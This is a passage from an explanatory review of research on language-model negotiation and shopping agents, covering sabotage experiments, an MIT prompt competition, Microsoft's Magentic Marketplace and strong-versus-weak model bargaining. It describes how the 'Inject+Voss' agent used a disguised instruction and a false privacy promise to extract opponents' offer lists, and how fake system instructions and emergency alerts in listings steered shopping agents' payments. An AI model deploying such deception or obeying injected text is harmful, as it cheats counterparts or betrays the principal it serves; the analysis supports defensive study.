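| Saboteur that picked its own victim | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |
| One greedy agent that wanted limits on the project | 57% |
| Greedy company leading the project | 27% |

The researchers ran each version about 20 times, so the difference between 81% and 63% could easily be chance. The drop to 27% is too big for that. But a greedy leader that prevents a deal hasn't exploited anyone, because it also misses out on the gains from the project.

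The better examples of exploitation come from games where the other agents gave in too much. An agent playing an environmental group, with instructions to be greedy, offered to support the other parties on issues it didn't care about in return for the strongest wildlife protection. In one game the others agreed to its demands, and the company then proposed a deal worth 49 points to itself, although its minimum was 55. When a saboteur was assigned a victim, the victim also scored lower on average in the final deals, especially if the saboteur wanted the same things as the company and the ministry. Saboteurs that chose their own victims had less influence. Other agents sometimes noticed that the saboteurs' proposals went against the majority, and often sided with the majority instead.

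A later replication makes the sabotage results look less reliable. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, ran the game ten times per version with newer models. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 70% of games without a saboteur, 70% when the saboteur was assigned a victim and 90% when the saboteur chose one. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, succeeded in 100%, 90% and 100% of games in the same three versions. Greed still cut success to 0% for GPT-4o mini and 30% for Qwen.

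García and colleagues also let the company write the final deal without hearing from anyone. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 80% to 90% of games alone and 80% after a full negotiation. The background information made the other parties' wishes fairly easy to guess, and the software accepted a deal on behalf of any party whose minimum it met, so the other agents never had to decide how to vote. If the company mostly ignored the conversation, a saboteur had little chance to mislead it. With another set of instructions, however, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 30% of games alone and 70% with the others, so conversation mattered at least some of the time.

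### What researchers believed by the end of 2024

None of these three experiments let agents meet again with a record of their earlier dealings. One NegotiationArena prompt ruled out future rounds. Abdelnabi and colleagues' agents could save private plans and read the last six messages, but only within one negotiation. Bianchi and colleagues mention earlier work that came closer. In 2023 Akata and colleagues studied language models in repeated games, and Fu and colleagues tried to improve buyers and sellers through self-play and in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt. The 2024 experiments could show that fresh copies of a model kept making the same mistake, but not whether a record of past losses would have helped.

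Researchers disagreed about how good the agents were. Deng and colleagues thought language models could bargain well with little help, and expected many of the detailed instructions they gave the models to become unnecessary as models improved. Kwon, Weiss and colleagues found in *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024) that GPT-4 was ahead on many negotiation tasks but still poor at writing replies that gave it a strategic advantage. Abdelnabi and colleagues noted that even GPT-4 struggled when they made their game harder, and suggested moderator agents to catch saboteurs.

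Researchers had good evidence that some mistakes came from using weak models. In the six-party game, GPT-3.5 revealed its secret scores in 25% of its answers and proposed deals below its own minimum 19% of the time. GPT-4 never revealed its scores and proposed such deals only 1.4% of the time. GPT-3.5 also accounted for most of the impossible trades and misread goals that Bianchi and colleagues described. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models still varied in how accurately they calculated and how well they followed instructions in *PieArena*, a benchmark based on business-school negotiations.

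All the evidence on anchoring, begging and offering more than the asking price came from GPT-4, the best negotiator overall in Bianchi and colleagues' comparison, so the use of weak models couldn't explain it. Nobody could yet say whether a more capable model would do better. Later researchers repeated the anchoring test with newer models.

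## 2025: an open negotiation competition and the use of prompt injection

Researchers wrote the agents' instructions in the 2024 experiments, but in February 2025 a group at MIT invited the public to write them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes this online competition, in which each entrant wrote one prompt for a bargaining agent and the agents then negotiated with one another. Because the entrants wanted to win, some looked for weaknesses that a researcher might not have thought to test. They could revise their prompts after a first round, so the competition was also a small test of whether designers correct their agents' mistakes after seeing some results.

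### How the competition worked

Over the two rounds, 278 people took part. Almost a third said they had considerable or extensive experience of negotiation, and about a fifth had no background in computer science.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so no entrant had a stronger model. The organizers put each entrant's prompt after a standard text that gave the agent's role and the facts of the case. This text also told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behavior on the entrant's advice. In trials, agents followed their prompts more closely with this instruction than without it. The instruction probably also made the prompts matter more than they would for an agent in ordinary use.

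In the first round, entrants practiced on the sale of a used lamp and then submitted an agent for a case they hadn't seen, the sale of a used table. After getting their results, they had five days to practice again and revise their prompts for the final. The final had three cases: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The chair sale was only about price, but the contracts had several terms, some of which mattered more to one side than to the other, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

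Each agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each case, once in each role. With 254 agents in the first round and 197 in the final, there were 180,098 negotiations in total. Some accounts give about 120,000, roughly the number in the final alone. The agents kept no memory of earlier negotiations.

The organizers scored four things:

- **Value claimed.** In the chair sale, this was the difference between the price and the agent's alternative. The buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120, and the seller could sell the chair back for $40. Failed talks counted as zero. In the contracts it was the agent's points, up to 3,500, with 500 for no deal.
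- **Value created.** This was the two sides' combined points, and it applied only to the contracts.
- **The other side's impression.** After each negotiation, the opposing agent filled in a questionnaire that researchers normally give to people.
- **Efficiency.** Agents scored better if they needed fewer messages to reach a deal.

These criteria overlap more than they seem to, because an agent that closed more deals gained on at least two of them, however good or bad its terms were. When two agents agreed on an employment contract, they nearly always created about 4,300 points between them, compared with 1,000 if the talks failed. Impression scores followed a similar pattern. In the chair sale, they averaged about 5.7 after a deal and hardly varied, although prices varied a lot. The published averages imply a score of about 3.4 after failed talks.

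### Warm agents and dominant agents

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and attention to the other side's needs, and dominance meant firmness in pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One researcher rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

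Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in every case. In the chair sale, where 68% of talks succeeded on average, the published figures imply a success rate of about 78% for a prompt 50 points warmer. But warm agents didn't get better terms. The next table multiplies the paper's coefficients by 50 to estimate how much more or less an agent with such a prompt would gain.

| Case | Average gain, all talks | 50 points warmer, all talks | 50 points warmer, completed deals | 50 points more dominant, completed deals |
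|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table (first round) | $37.34 | +$6 | −$6 | no clear difference |
| Chair | $27.64 | +$3 | no clear difference | +$4 |
| Employment | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | +28 |
| Rental | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | no clear difference |

Warm agents did better overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal. Dominant agents claimed more in completed deals, but only in the chair sale and the employment contract. In the chair sale, the extra $4 was 5% of the $80 that the buyer and seller had to divide. Warmth and dominance together explained no more than about 1% of the variation in what agents got from individual negotiations.

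Other things in the prompts clearly mattered. The best agent in the chair sale averaged $49.13 and the worst $9.80, although both ran on the same model. (Instructions had a much weaker effect in the markets that Anthropic later ran.)

All of these results are correlations. The organizers didn't assign warmth at random, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways. Warm agents can't have done better through an easier draw, because every agent faced the same opponents. One successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt called for empathy and endless questions, but also for an extreme opening offer and a check that every counteroffer moved the price in the right direction. Any of these might explain its success. An agent whose entire prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible" was at the low end of both scales.

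The pattern fits Bianchi and colleagues' results with insults in the ultimatum game, where failed talks also cancelled out the gains from completed deals.

According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the study, other agents routinely walked away from an agent called "The Art of the Deal" because of its tactics. Its prompt told it to lie, threaten and attack. But in the conversation that Vaccaro and colleagues print, the price is enough to explain why the agent failed. It refused to sell the chair for less than $140, so the buyer left to get one from the shop for $120.

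Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

Longer conversations were also more likely to end without a deal. Their length may not have caused the failures, since agents that start far apart usually need more messages and also fail more often. Dominance may partly explain the link, as a prompt 50 points more dominant was associated with about two extra messages per conversation.

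The printed conversations also contain simple mistakes about price. A very warm seller, "Mr. Nice Guy", asked $100 for the chair. The buyer mentioned the shop's price of $120 and asked for something closer to that, and the seller came down to $90. Each had argued against its own interest, much as GPT-4 did when it offered sellers more than they had asked. They settled on $80, halfway between their alternatives, so the confusion can't be seen from the result alone. In another conversation, a buyer paid Therapist 2.0 $126 for the chair and a small cushion. The buyer would have done better at the shop unless the cushion was worth at least $6 to it.

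### How one agent got others to reveal their offers

One agent in the competition, "Inject+Voss", combined prompt injection with a haggling tactic meant for people. Its designer, Taivo Pungas, writes in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* that it won first place for value claimed, but Vaccaro and colleagues rank it second on that measure. The prize and the paper's ranking may have been based on different cases, since Pungas says the contract with the most terms decided the competition.

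Pungas is an executive at Pactum, the negotiation-software firm that Walmart uses, and he published his account on the company's website. The account is a good source for what he tried, but he has a commercial interest in the lessons he draws.

He couldn't see the software around his prompt, so he worked by trial and error. He tried to convince other agents that they had already offered him a better price, and to trigger the model's safety training. Neither worked. He had more success when he pretended to have lost the other side's offers and asked for a reminder, which often revealed something close to the agent's limit. He could also find the limit by proposing steadily worse terms and adding absurd extras, such as bags of chips or a wedding invitation, to keep the conversation going.

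His final agent, Inject+Voss, first asked the other agent to list the offers it was prepared to make, down to its last one. Inject+Voss made the request look like a routine instruction and falsely promised that the answer would stay private. If the other agent complied, Inject+Voss could accept the last offer on the list.

The second step came from Chris Voss, the author of a popular book on negotiation. Instead of making a counteroffer, the negotiator asks how he could possibly accept the other side's proposal, leaving the other side to improve it. Inject+Voss used this question when an agent offered less than it had already disclosed, or refused to disclose anything. If the agent refused, Inject+Voss was prompted to keep asking until it had heard the same offer five times in a row. By then the other agent had probably stopped making concessions.

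A person would probably see that the request for a list was improper, as Walsh points out, but language models are built to follow instructions. The competition's software may have made this worse. Pungas later learned that it passed each opponent's message to the model as a "user" message, the format chatbots normally use for requests from the person they are helping, although each message carried a label giving the speaker's role.

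Vaccaro and colleagues print one example, in which Inject+Voss is selling the chair. The buyer first offered $100. After the injection, it listed offers of $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss accepted $120. The seller got all of the $80 surplus. The buyer was no worse off than if it had gone to the shop, so by the simplest test the result was not bad. But this is exploitation in the strict sense, because the seller gained by getting the buyer to follow an opponent's instruction, and could presumably do the same to any other agent with this weakness.

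The injection revealed little new in that conversation, because the buyer had mentioned the shop's $120 price in its first message. Buyers mentioned it at some point in every chair negotiation that Vaccaro and colleagues print. The seller did gain an offer to pay that much. Buyers usually cite the shop's price to argue for a lower one, but a buyer who lists $120 as an offer has agreed to pay it if the seller accepts. Pungas noticed that agents tended to stand by whatever they had disclosed, and this consistency may have helped him more than the information did.

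It's also hard to say how much of the agent's success came from injection. The prompt combined a request for offers, a false promise of privacy and a refusal to settle early. In his own tests, Pungas often got useful answers just by asking for a reminder. That is closer to an ordinary question combined with a lie than to an attempt to replace the other agent's instructions. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to remove one part of the prompt at a time and rerun the agent against the same opponents.

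### How the organizers ranked the attack

The organizers allowed the injection and judged Inject+Voss by the same four criteria as every other agent. Its opponents rated it poorly, which put it in the bottom 12% of agents on that measure and lowered its overall standing. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that exploitation damages relationships between AI agents much as it does between people.

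But the ratings mostly depended on whether the agents reached a deal, so the low score probably reflects failed talks more than any awareness of being tricked. The buyer who paid $120 may well have given Inject+Voss a good rating. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI ratings of human negotiations correlated with people's own ratings (0.576, where 1 is a perfect match). That is some reason to take the questionnaire seriously, but it doesn't show that an agent can tell when someone has exploited it.

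The ranking also depends on what the organizers chose to reward. A firm that expects to deal with a supplier for years might care about the impression it makes on that supplier, but one buying a single chair might care only about the price, and would have good reason to prefer Inject+Voss to most of the agents that ranked above it.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", won without prompt injection. Its prompt told it to write a long analysis of its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted before negotiating, and to hide the analysis from its opponent. It earned more points in the contracts than any other agent, and came second for the impression it made and third for value created. An agent could therefore do very well for its principal without tricking anyone, at least when both sides could gain from a good trade.

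### What entrants learned between the rounds

Vaccaro and colleagues compared the prompts of 157 people who entered both rounds. On average, the second prompts were less warm and more dominant than the first. The researchers suggest that competition pushed entrants toward tougher agents.

After seeing their first-round results, entrants revised their agents and on average moved away from warmth, though the results gave them little reason to. In the table sale, agents with warmer prompts had claimed more value on average, and dominance had made no clear difference. But entrants had learned only how their own agents compared with others, and hadn't seen an analysis of which styles worked. Vaccaro told Walsh that many participants assumed a ruthless agent would do best, and a poor result may have persuaded some of them that their agent hadn't been ruthless enough. Dominance did help a little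 in the chair sale in the final, so the change wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Practice helped the attacker more than the defender. Pungas could try a trick, watch it fail and try another without penalty, while a defender had to guess which tricks opponents would use. Some entrants did write defenses into their prompts. Therapist 2.0 was instructed never to reveal its limit and warned about opponents' ruses, and NegoMate was instructed to hide its reasoning. But Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test tactics of this kind systematically, so nobody knows how well such instructions held up against the injection.

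Inject+Voss was the agent that Pungas submitted for the final, and by the time the results came out, his rivals could no longer change their prompts. It faced 196 opponents in 1,176 negotiations, and it couldn't have finished second for value claimed unless it had done well against a good many of them. But because the agents had no memory, the last opponent was as unprepared as the first. There was no further round in which designers who had seen the attack could try to block it. The final is good evidence that one attack could work on agents with many different prompts, provided they ran on the same small model. It can't show how long the attack would have lasted once everyone knew about it. (A later experiment tried injections in business listings instead of in conversation.)

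The lack of repeated meetings also weakens the organizers' comparison of their competition to the tournaments it was modeled on, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In those tournaments, computer programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player is tempted to betray the other. Vaccaro notes in the press release that "nice" strategies succeeded there, just as warm agents did in the MIT competition. But Axelrod's programs played each opponent many times and could punish a betrayal on the next move, which is a large part of why nice strategies succeeded. Agents in the MIT competition had no later encounters in which warmth could be rewarded. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that the benefits of warmth might grow or shrink if agents could remember one another.

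To fix these weaknesses, Pungas recommends letting the language model handle only the conversation, while ordinary software does the arithmetic and checks every deal against the principal's limits. Such a check would have stopped the buyer from paying $126 when the shop charged $120, assuming the check gave the cushion no value. It would have allowed the $120 sale to Inject+Voss, because that price was exactly at the buyer's limit. To prevent that sale, the designers could have kept the limit out of the model's prompt, so that the model couldn't disclose it, and had separate software decide which offers to make.

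## Late 2025: a simulated marketplace in which agents took the first offer

Buyers in the MIT competition faced one seller at a time, with a shop as their only alternative. In most markets, a buyer can ask several sellers for offers and take the best one. In October 2025, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University published Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which agents could do this. Most of them bought from whichever business made the first offer.

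### How the market works

The larger version of the market had 100 agents buying for fictional customers and 300 selling for fictional businesses. The smaller version had 33 buyers and 99 sellers. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and contractors in the other. Each customer wanted one to three items or services, plus one or two extras such as outdoor seating.

A purchase had four steps:

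1. Search. The customer's agent writes a query and gets a list of businesses with short descriptions, ten to a page.
2. Messages. It asks some of them about prices, menus and extras.
3. Proposal. A business's agent sends a formal offer that lists the items, quantities and prices.
4. Payment. The customer's agent accepts an offer by paying for it.

Only the customers' agents could search, so a business had to wait until one of them got in touch.

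Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = (value × fit) − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and every extra the customer wanted, and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the items, so a customer who pays the average price gains exactly as much as the business takes in. These are the scores for an order that costs $11 on average:

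| Purchase | Value × fit | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the average price | $22 | $11 | $11 |
| Everything, at a cheaper restaurant | $22 | $9 | $13 |
| The right food, but no outdoor seating | $0 | $9 | −$9 |
| No purchase | $0 | $0 | $0 |

By this measure, a cheap meal at the wrong restaurant is worse than no meal. The researchers told each agent what its customer wanted and what the order cost on average, and instructed it to find the cheapest business that met every requirement. They call the total utility of all customers in the market "consumer welfare".

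They tested six commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. They also tested three smaller models that anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-4b and Qwen3-14b. They ran each experiment five times.

### Which offer the agents took

Bansal and colleagues tested separately whether agents favored the business at the top of the search results and whether they favored the one that made the first offer. To test the effect of search order, they used three identical businesses and changed only their order. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4b chose the business at the bottom 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

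The order of the offers had a much larger effect. In a summary on Microsoft's website, Bansal and colleagues give these shares:

| Model | Took first offer | Took second offer | Took third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Qwen3-14b took none of the offers. It was bad at using the market in general, and often stopped before paying for anything.

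GPT-4.1 showed the paper's mildest bias when hiring contractors. It took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, so the first business was 4.5 times as likely as the third to make the sale. That is well below the 10- to 30-fold advantage given in the abstract, which attributes a severe bias to all models and doesn't mention this result. Three models in the table fall within the abstract's range, with ratios of 12, 13 and 14. Two others have no ratio because they never took the third offer.

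The ratios also seem to depend on very few purchases. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests each model made only 15 purchases, perhaps for three customers in each of five runs. In that case, Sonnet 4.5's 6.7% would be a single purchase. If one more purchase had gone to the third business instead of the first, the ratio would have dropped from 14 to 6.5.

The preference for first offers is still too strong to be due to chance. If the 15 purchases were independent, an agent that picked at random among three offers would take the first at least nine times, as GPT-4.1 did, in about 3% of experiments. It would take the first all 15 times in about one in 14 million experiments.

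### Whether taking the first offer cost anything

If the three offers were identical, the customer lost nothing when an agent took the first. Bansal and colleagues say that the businesses were identical in the test of search results. They don't say so explicitly for the test of offers, although identical businesses would be the obvious way to isolate the effect of order.

According to Bansal and colleagues, the agents accepted the first offer without waiting for the others. This is different from comparing three identical offers and choosing the earliest to break the tie. An agent that pays before the second offer arrives can't check whether the two are the same, and would have paid even if the second had been half the price. Its failure to compare is therefore a flaw even when the offers are identical and it loses nothing by taking the first.

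Identical offers would also undermine the paper's claim that agents favored "response speed over quality", because no business would have been better than the others. Bansal repeated the claim in a talk about the project, saying that speed beats quality, and *PriceBench* repeats the figure of 10 to 30 times in the same terms.

A better test would lower the price of the later offers a little at a time until the agent stopped choosing the first. The discount needed would measure the bias in money. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) does something similar for marketing, by calculating how much more an AI shopper will pay for a product with a given sales claim. Its shoppers also strongly preferred the first option, and the researchers had to control for this.

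The researchers drew each business's prices independently around an average, which allows a rough estimate of the possible loss. If three suitable offers have normally distributed prices with a standard deviation of σ, the cheapest is on average about 0.85σ below the mean. With an average price of $11 and a standard deviation of $2, a customer who compares all three would pay about $9.30 on average, while one who takes the first would pay $11. Comparing would raise the customer's gain, as defined by the formula, from $11 to about $12.70.

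The real loss in the full market may have been smaller. In one version, the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its customer's request. GPT-4.1 and Gemini then came very close to the highest possible welfare and did better than a rule that chose at random among the businesses meeting every requirement. An agent that bought from the first suitable business to reply should do only about as well as that rule, provided that faster businesses weren't also cheaper.

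So Gemini must have found good prices, even though it took the first offer 86.7% of the time in the other test. It may have asked about prices by message and requested a formal offer only from the cheapest business. The three suggested businesses may also have been cheaper than average. An agent can compare prices before it receives a first formal offer, and counting which offer it accepts won't show this.

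Other experiments have found clearer losses. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller that dealt only with the buyer who made the highest opening offer, $10.50, and never approached another whose budget was $40.11. After training, the agent stopped making this mistake. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents had to agree on how to divide resources. When one proposed a division, it usually did so in the first message, before either side had shared any information. The proposal looked reasonable, so the other agent tended to accept it instead of looking for a better one, and more often than not the pair ended up with a worse result than they could have had.

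### False claims and hidden instructions

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could win customers by deceiving their agents. They rewrote some business descriptions to include one of five tactics and compared them with honest descriptions. Three tactics were familiar from advertising aimed at people: false credentials, invented reviews and popularity figures, and warnings that rival businesses were dangerous. The other two were prompt injections. The basic one was a fake system instruction to choose the business, and the strong one was a fake emergency alert with instructions to avoid its competitors.

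A customer's score depended only on items, extras and price, so even a real award would have been irrelevant to it. An agent that chose a restaurant for its credentials was therefore making a mistake by the standard of its instructions. Many real customers would care about an award, though, so an agent that ignored awards completely wouldn't always serve its principal well.

The researchers measured how many of three possible payments a dishonest business received. The tactics had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. (The website's text attributes this result to Sonnet 4, but the chart beside it is labeled Sonnet 4.5, as in the paper.) GPT-4.1 and Gemini also resisted most of the tactics, although in the restaurant market the strong injection cost honest businesses some of Gemini's payments.

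The other models did much worse. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b to send every payment to the dishonest business. False credentials and invented reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Qwen3-14b made few payments to anyone, so its few payments to dishonest businesses are weak evidence that it resisted manipulation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was therefore the hardest model to deceive and one of the worst at comparing offers. It took the first offer 93.3% of the time in one set of results and 100% in another. A company that tested it only for resistance to manipulation would have concluded it was a safe shopping agent, even though a business could gain an advantage over its rivals simply by answering first.

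These weaknesses probably need different fixes. A model can learn to distrust a fake emergency alert because its text is suspicious, but a quick, honest offer at an ordinary price contains nothing to distrust. The agent's mistake is accepting it without comparing it with others. The marketplace could help by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together in random order. This would remove the reward for speed, though an agent that still picked the top offer would be choosing at random.

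*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) is less reassuring about how well good models resist sales language. It tested whether a fictional brand could win recommendations away from a real one with identical specifications. Claims that looked like evidence, such as clinical trials or user testimonials, succeeded 50% to 73% of the time, compared with only about 10% to 13% for open sales pressure, such as warnings that stock was running out. With the GPT model, the success rate of authority claims rose from 15% to 92.5% as the wording went from subtle to aggressive.

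The products in that experiment were identical, so a model could let a claim break the tie without leaving the customer worse off. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested models on choices with a right answer, where following the claim meant choosing wrongly. Prestigious affiliations cut accuracy by as much as 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claims about large sales cut accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5% across all the models tested.

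Praise alone can also sway agents. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) studied how agents choose between software tools, such as weather services, from their descriptions. Adding heavy praise for a tool raised the share of agents choosing it by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as adding a fact the agents could check. A warning in the agents' instructions changed the behavior of only one model in five.

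List order also mattered there, unlike for the best models in Magentic Marketplace. When two tools had identical descriptions, the first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude preferred the second. Commercial models may therefore still be sensitive to list order. Those in Magentic Marketplace may have been less affected because they could get more useful information by messaging the businesses.

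### More search results, worse purchases

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, welfare fell for every model they tested. A longer list ought to help an agent find a better deal, since it can read a hundred results much faster than a person can. The table gives approximate welfare totals for the restaurant market, where the best possible total was about 2,200.

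| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |

(The website's text gives GPT-5's final total as 1,400, but its chart shows about 1,100, which agrees with the 44% fall in the paper.)

With 100 customers, Sonnet 4's utility per customer fell from $18 to $6. It often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. A purchase from one of those businesses lowers total utility, since the customer pays and gets no value.

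Bansal and colleagues stress that GPT-5 did only minimal reasoning before it acted in these experiments. More reasoning might have helped it ignore unsuitable businesses, so its result isn't a fair measure of what it could do at the time.

Most of the models didn't use the longer list to contact more businesses. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o sent about 5 to 10 messages per customer however many results they had, and Sonnet 4 sent 10 to 15. GPT-5 went up to about 40. Only Gemini kept contacting more businesses as the list grew, reaching over 110 messages per customer, but its purchases still got worse.

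Bansal and colleagues suggest that first-proposal bias may be part of the reason. An agent that contacts more businesses will contact more unsuitable ones, and one of these may be the first to make an offer. The extra conversations also add to the text the model has to keep track of. This would explain how a bias that is harmless in a market of three identical businesses could become harmful in a bigger one.

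The pattern across models doesn't fit this explanation very well. GPT-4o took the first offer every time in the order test, yet it lost the least from the longer list, 4.3% by the paper's figures, probably because it contacted so few businesses. At least for Sonnet 4, choosing the wrong businesses to contact seems to have mattered more than accepting offers too early. The researchers could have separated the two effects by making each agent wait for all its offers before paying and then measuring welfare again.

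### No learning between purchases

Agents in Magentic Marketplace could not learn from a bad purchase. Bansal and colleagues describe the markets as static because neither the agents nor the market had to adapt to past requests and outcomes.

The businesses couldn't learn from experience either. A business that lost a sale by answering second had no way to find out why and answer sooner the next time, and a fast business couldn't discover that it might charge $15 for an $11 order and still make the sale. Charging that much would be exploitation in the strict sense, and it would leave the customer with $7 of utility when a $9 offer arriving a moment later would have given $13. Bansal and colleagues warn that first-proposal bias could start a race to respond quickly, with businesses spending money on speed instead of better products. This is a plausible prediction, but businesses that couldn't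 learn had no way to start such a race in the simulation.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the first-offer test with the several generations of models released since. The closest follow-up is Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, from May 2026. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4.1 as buyers, each facing a single seller running on Gemini 3 Flash. The seller always opened by asking for more than the buyer's limit, so the buyer had to bargain to get an acceptable deal.

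The buyers nearly always reached a deal but kept almost none of the surplus. If a seller would accept as little as $40 and a buyer would pay up to $60, the typical price would be close to $60. Microsoft also compared each buyer's moves with those of a simple program that gathered information, opened low and conceded slowly. GPT-4.1 did badly on both price and process in 95% of its negotiations. The three newer models mostly behaved much more like the program, but they got less than half of the surplus in roughly 90% of their negotiations.

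The newer models were more careful than GPT-4.1, but their principals gained little from it. Telling GPT-5.4 to consult every source and push for the best result raised its share of the surplus by 12 percentage points, or $2.40 in the example. These results don't show whether the newer models would wait for a second offer, because there was never a second seller. Microsoft also treated every negotiation separately, so these agents had no more chance to learn than the earlier ones.

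*BazaarBench* (2026) runs for longer, simulating 30 days of a second-hand market with 100 agents. The agents use GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini, and the goods are based on real eBay listings. Researchers can then switch 20 of the agents to another model while every agent keeps its belongings and history. The aim is to trace safety failures to the transactions they affect, but the design could also show whether buyers start comparing offers after overpaying once.

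The resource-sharing experiment in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* suggests what might happen. Its agents played several rounds together and could reuse an earlier division. They repeated the same division only 0.6% of the time after a round in which they had claimed more than was available, but 55.1% of the time after a round without that problem, often when a better division was possible. A mediocre division, unlike an excessive claim, gave them no obvious sign that they should change it.

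## Stronger models against weaker ones, from simulated sales to real goods

In the MIT competition, every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, so a designer could beat the others only by writing a better prompt. Outside a competition, one side may have a better model. To find out how much a better model helps, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models sell products to one another in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Anthropic later ran a similar test using two of its own models and its employees' belongings.

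### Nine models bargain over cars, gadgets and houses

Zhu and colleagues collected the list prices of 100 real products (vehicles, electronics and real estate) and had GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller. The buyer and seller agents both knew the list price, but only the seller knew the cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The buyer was told to get the lowest price it could within its budget, and the seller was told to get the highest price without going below cost. They could talk for up to 30 rounds.

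Every model played both roles against all nine, itself included, over 50 of the products. The researchers ran each pairing once at each of five budgets, which makes 20,250 negotiations. One product in the collection was a Toyota Camry with a list price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596, which gives these budgets:

| Buyer's budget | Amount for the Camry | Prices within both sides' limits |
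|---|---|---|
| 20% above the list price | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| The list price | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Halfway between cost and list price | $24,296 | $21,596 to $24,296 |
| The seller's cost | $21,596 | $21,596 only |
| 20% below cost | $17,277 | none |

OpenAI's o3 got the biggest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came close behind, and GPT-3.5 was the worst in both roles. But o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 12 times as much.

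Models from different companies differ in many ways besides size, so the researchers also tested six sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. The larger versions generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

To measure how unequal pairings affect price, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 cases in which all seven pairs in the table below reached a deal. The table applies each pair's average discount to the Camry.

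| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Price of the Camry | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $25,346 | $3,750 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $26,188 | $4,592 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | $26,147 | $4,551 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $25,624 | $4,028 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $22,311 | $715 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | $23,461 | $1,865 |
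| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | $23,953 | $2,357 |

The paper reports that weak sellers earned up to 14.13% less. This understates their lost profit, because 14.13% is the fall in the average price, and the seller still has to cover its costs. In the Camry example, replacing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-3.5 as the seller cuts profit by about 81%.

Weak buyers paid about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did. That figure mostly reflects houses, since the average payment was over $1.4 million. The average discounts, which give a phone and a house equal weight, suggest a slightly bigger loss.

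### Broken limits and prices above the list

The agents also made deals that their instructions ruled out. These are the shares of all negotiations in which each model went over its budget as a buyer or below cost as a seller:

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
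| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
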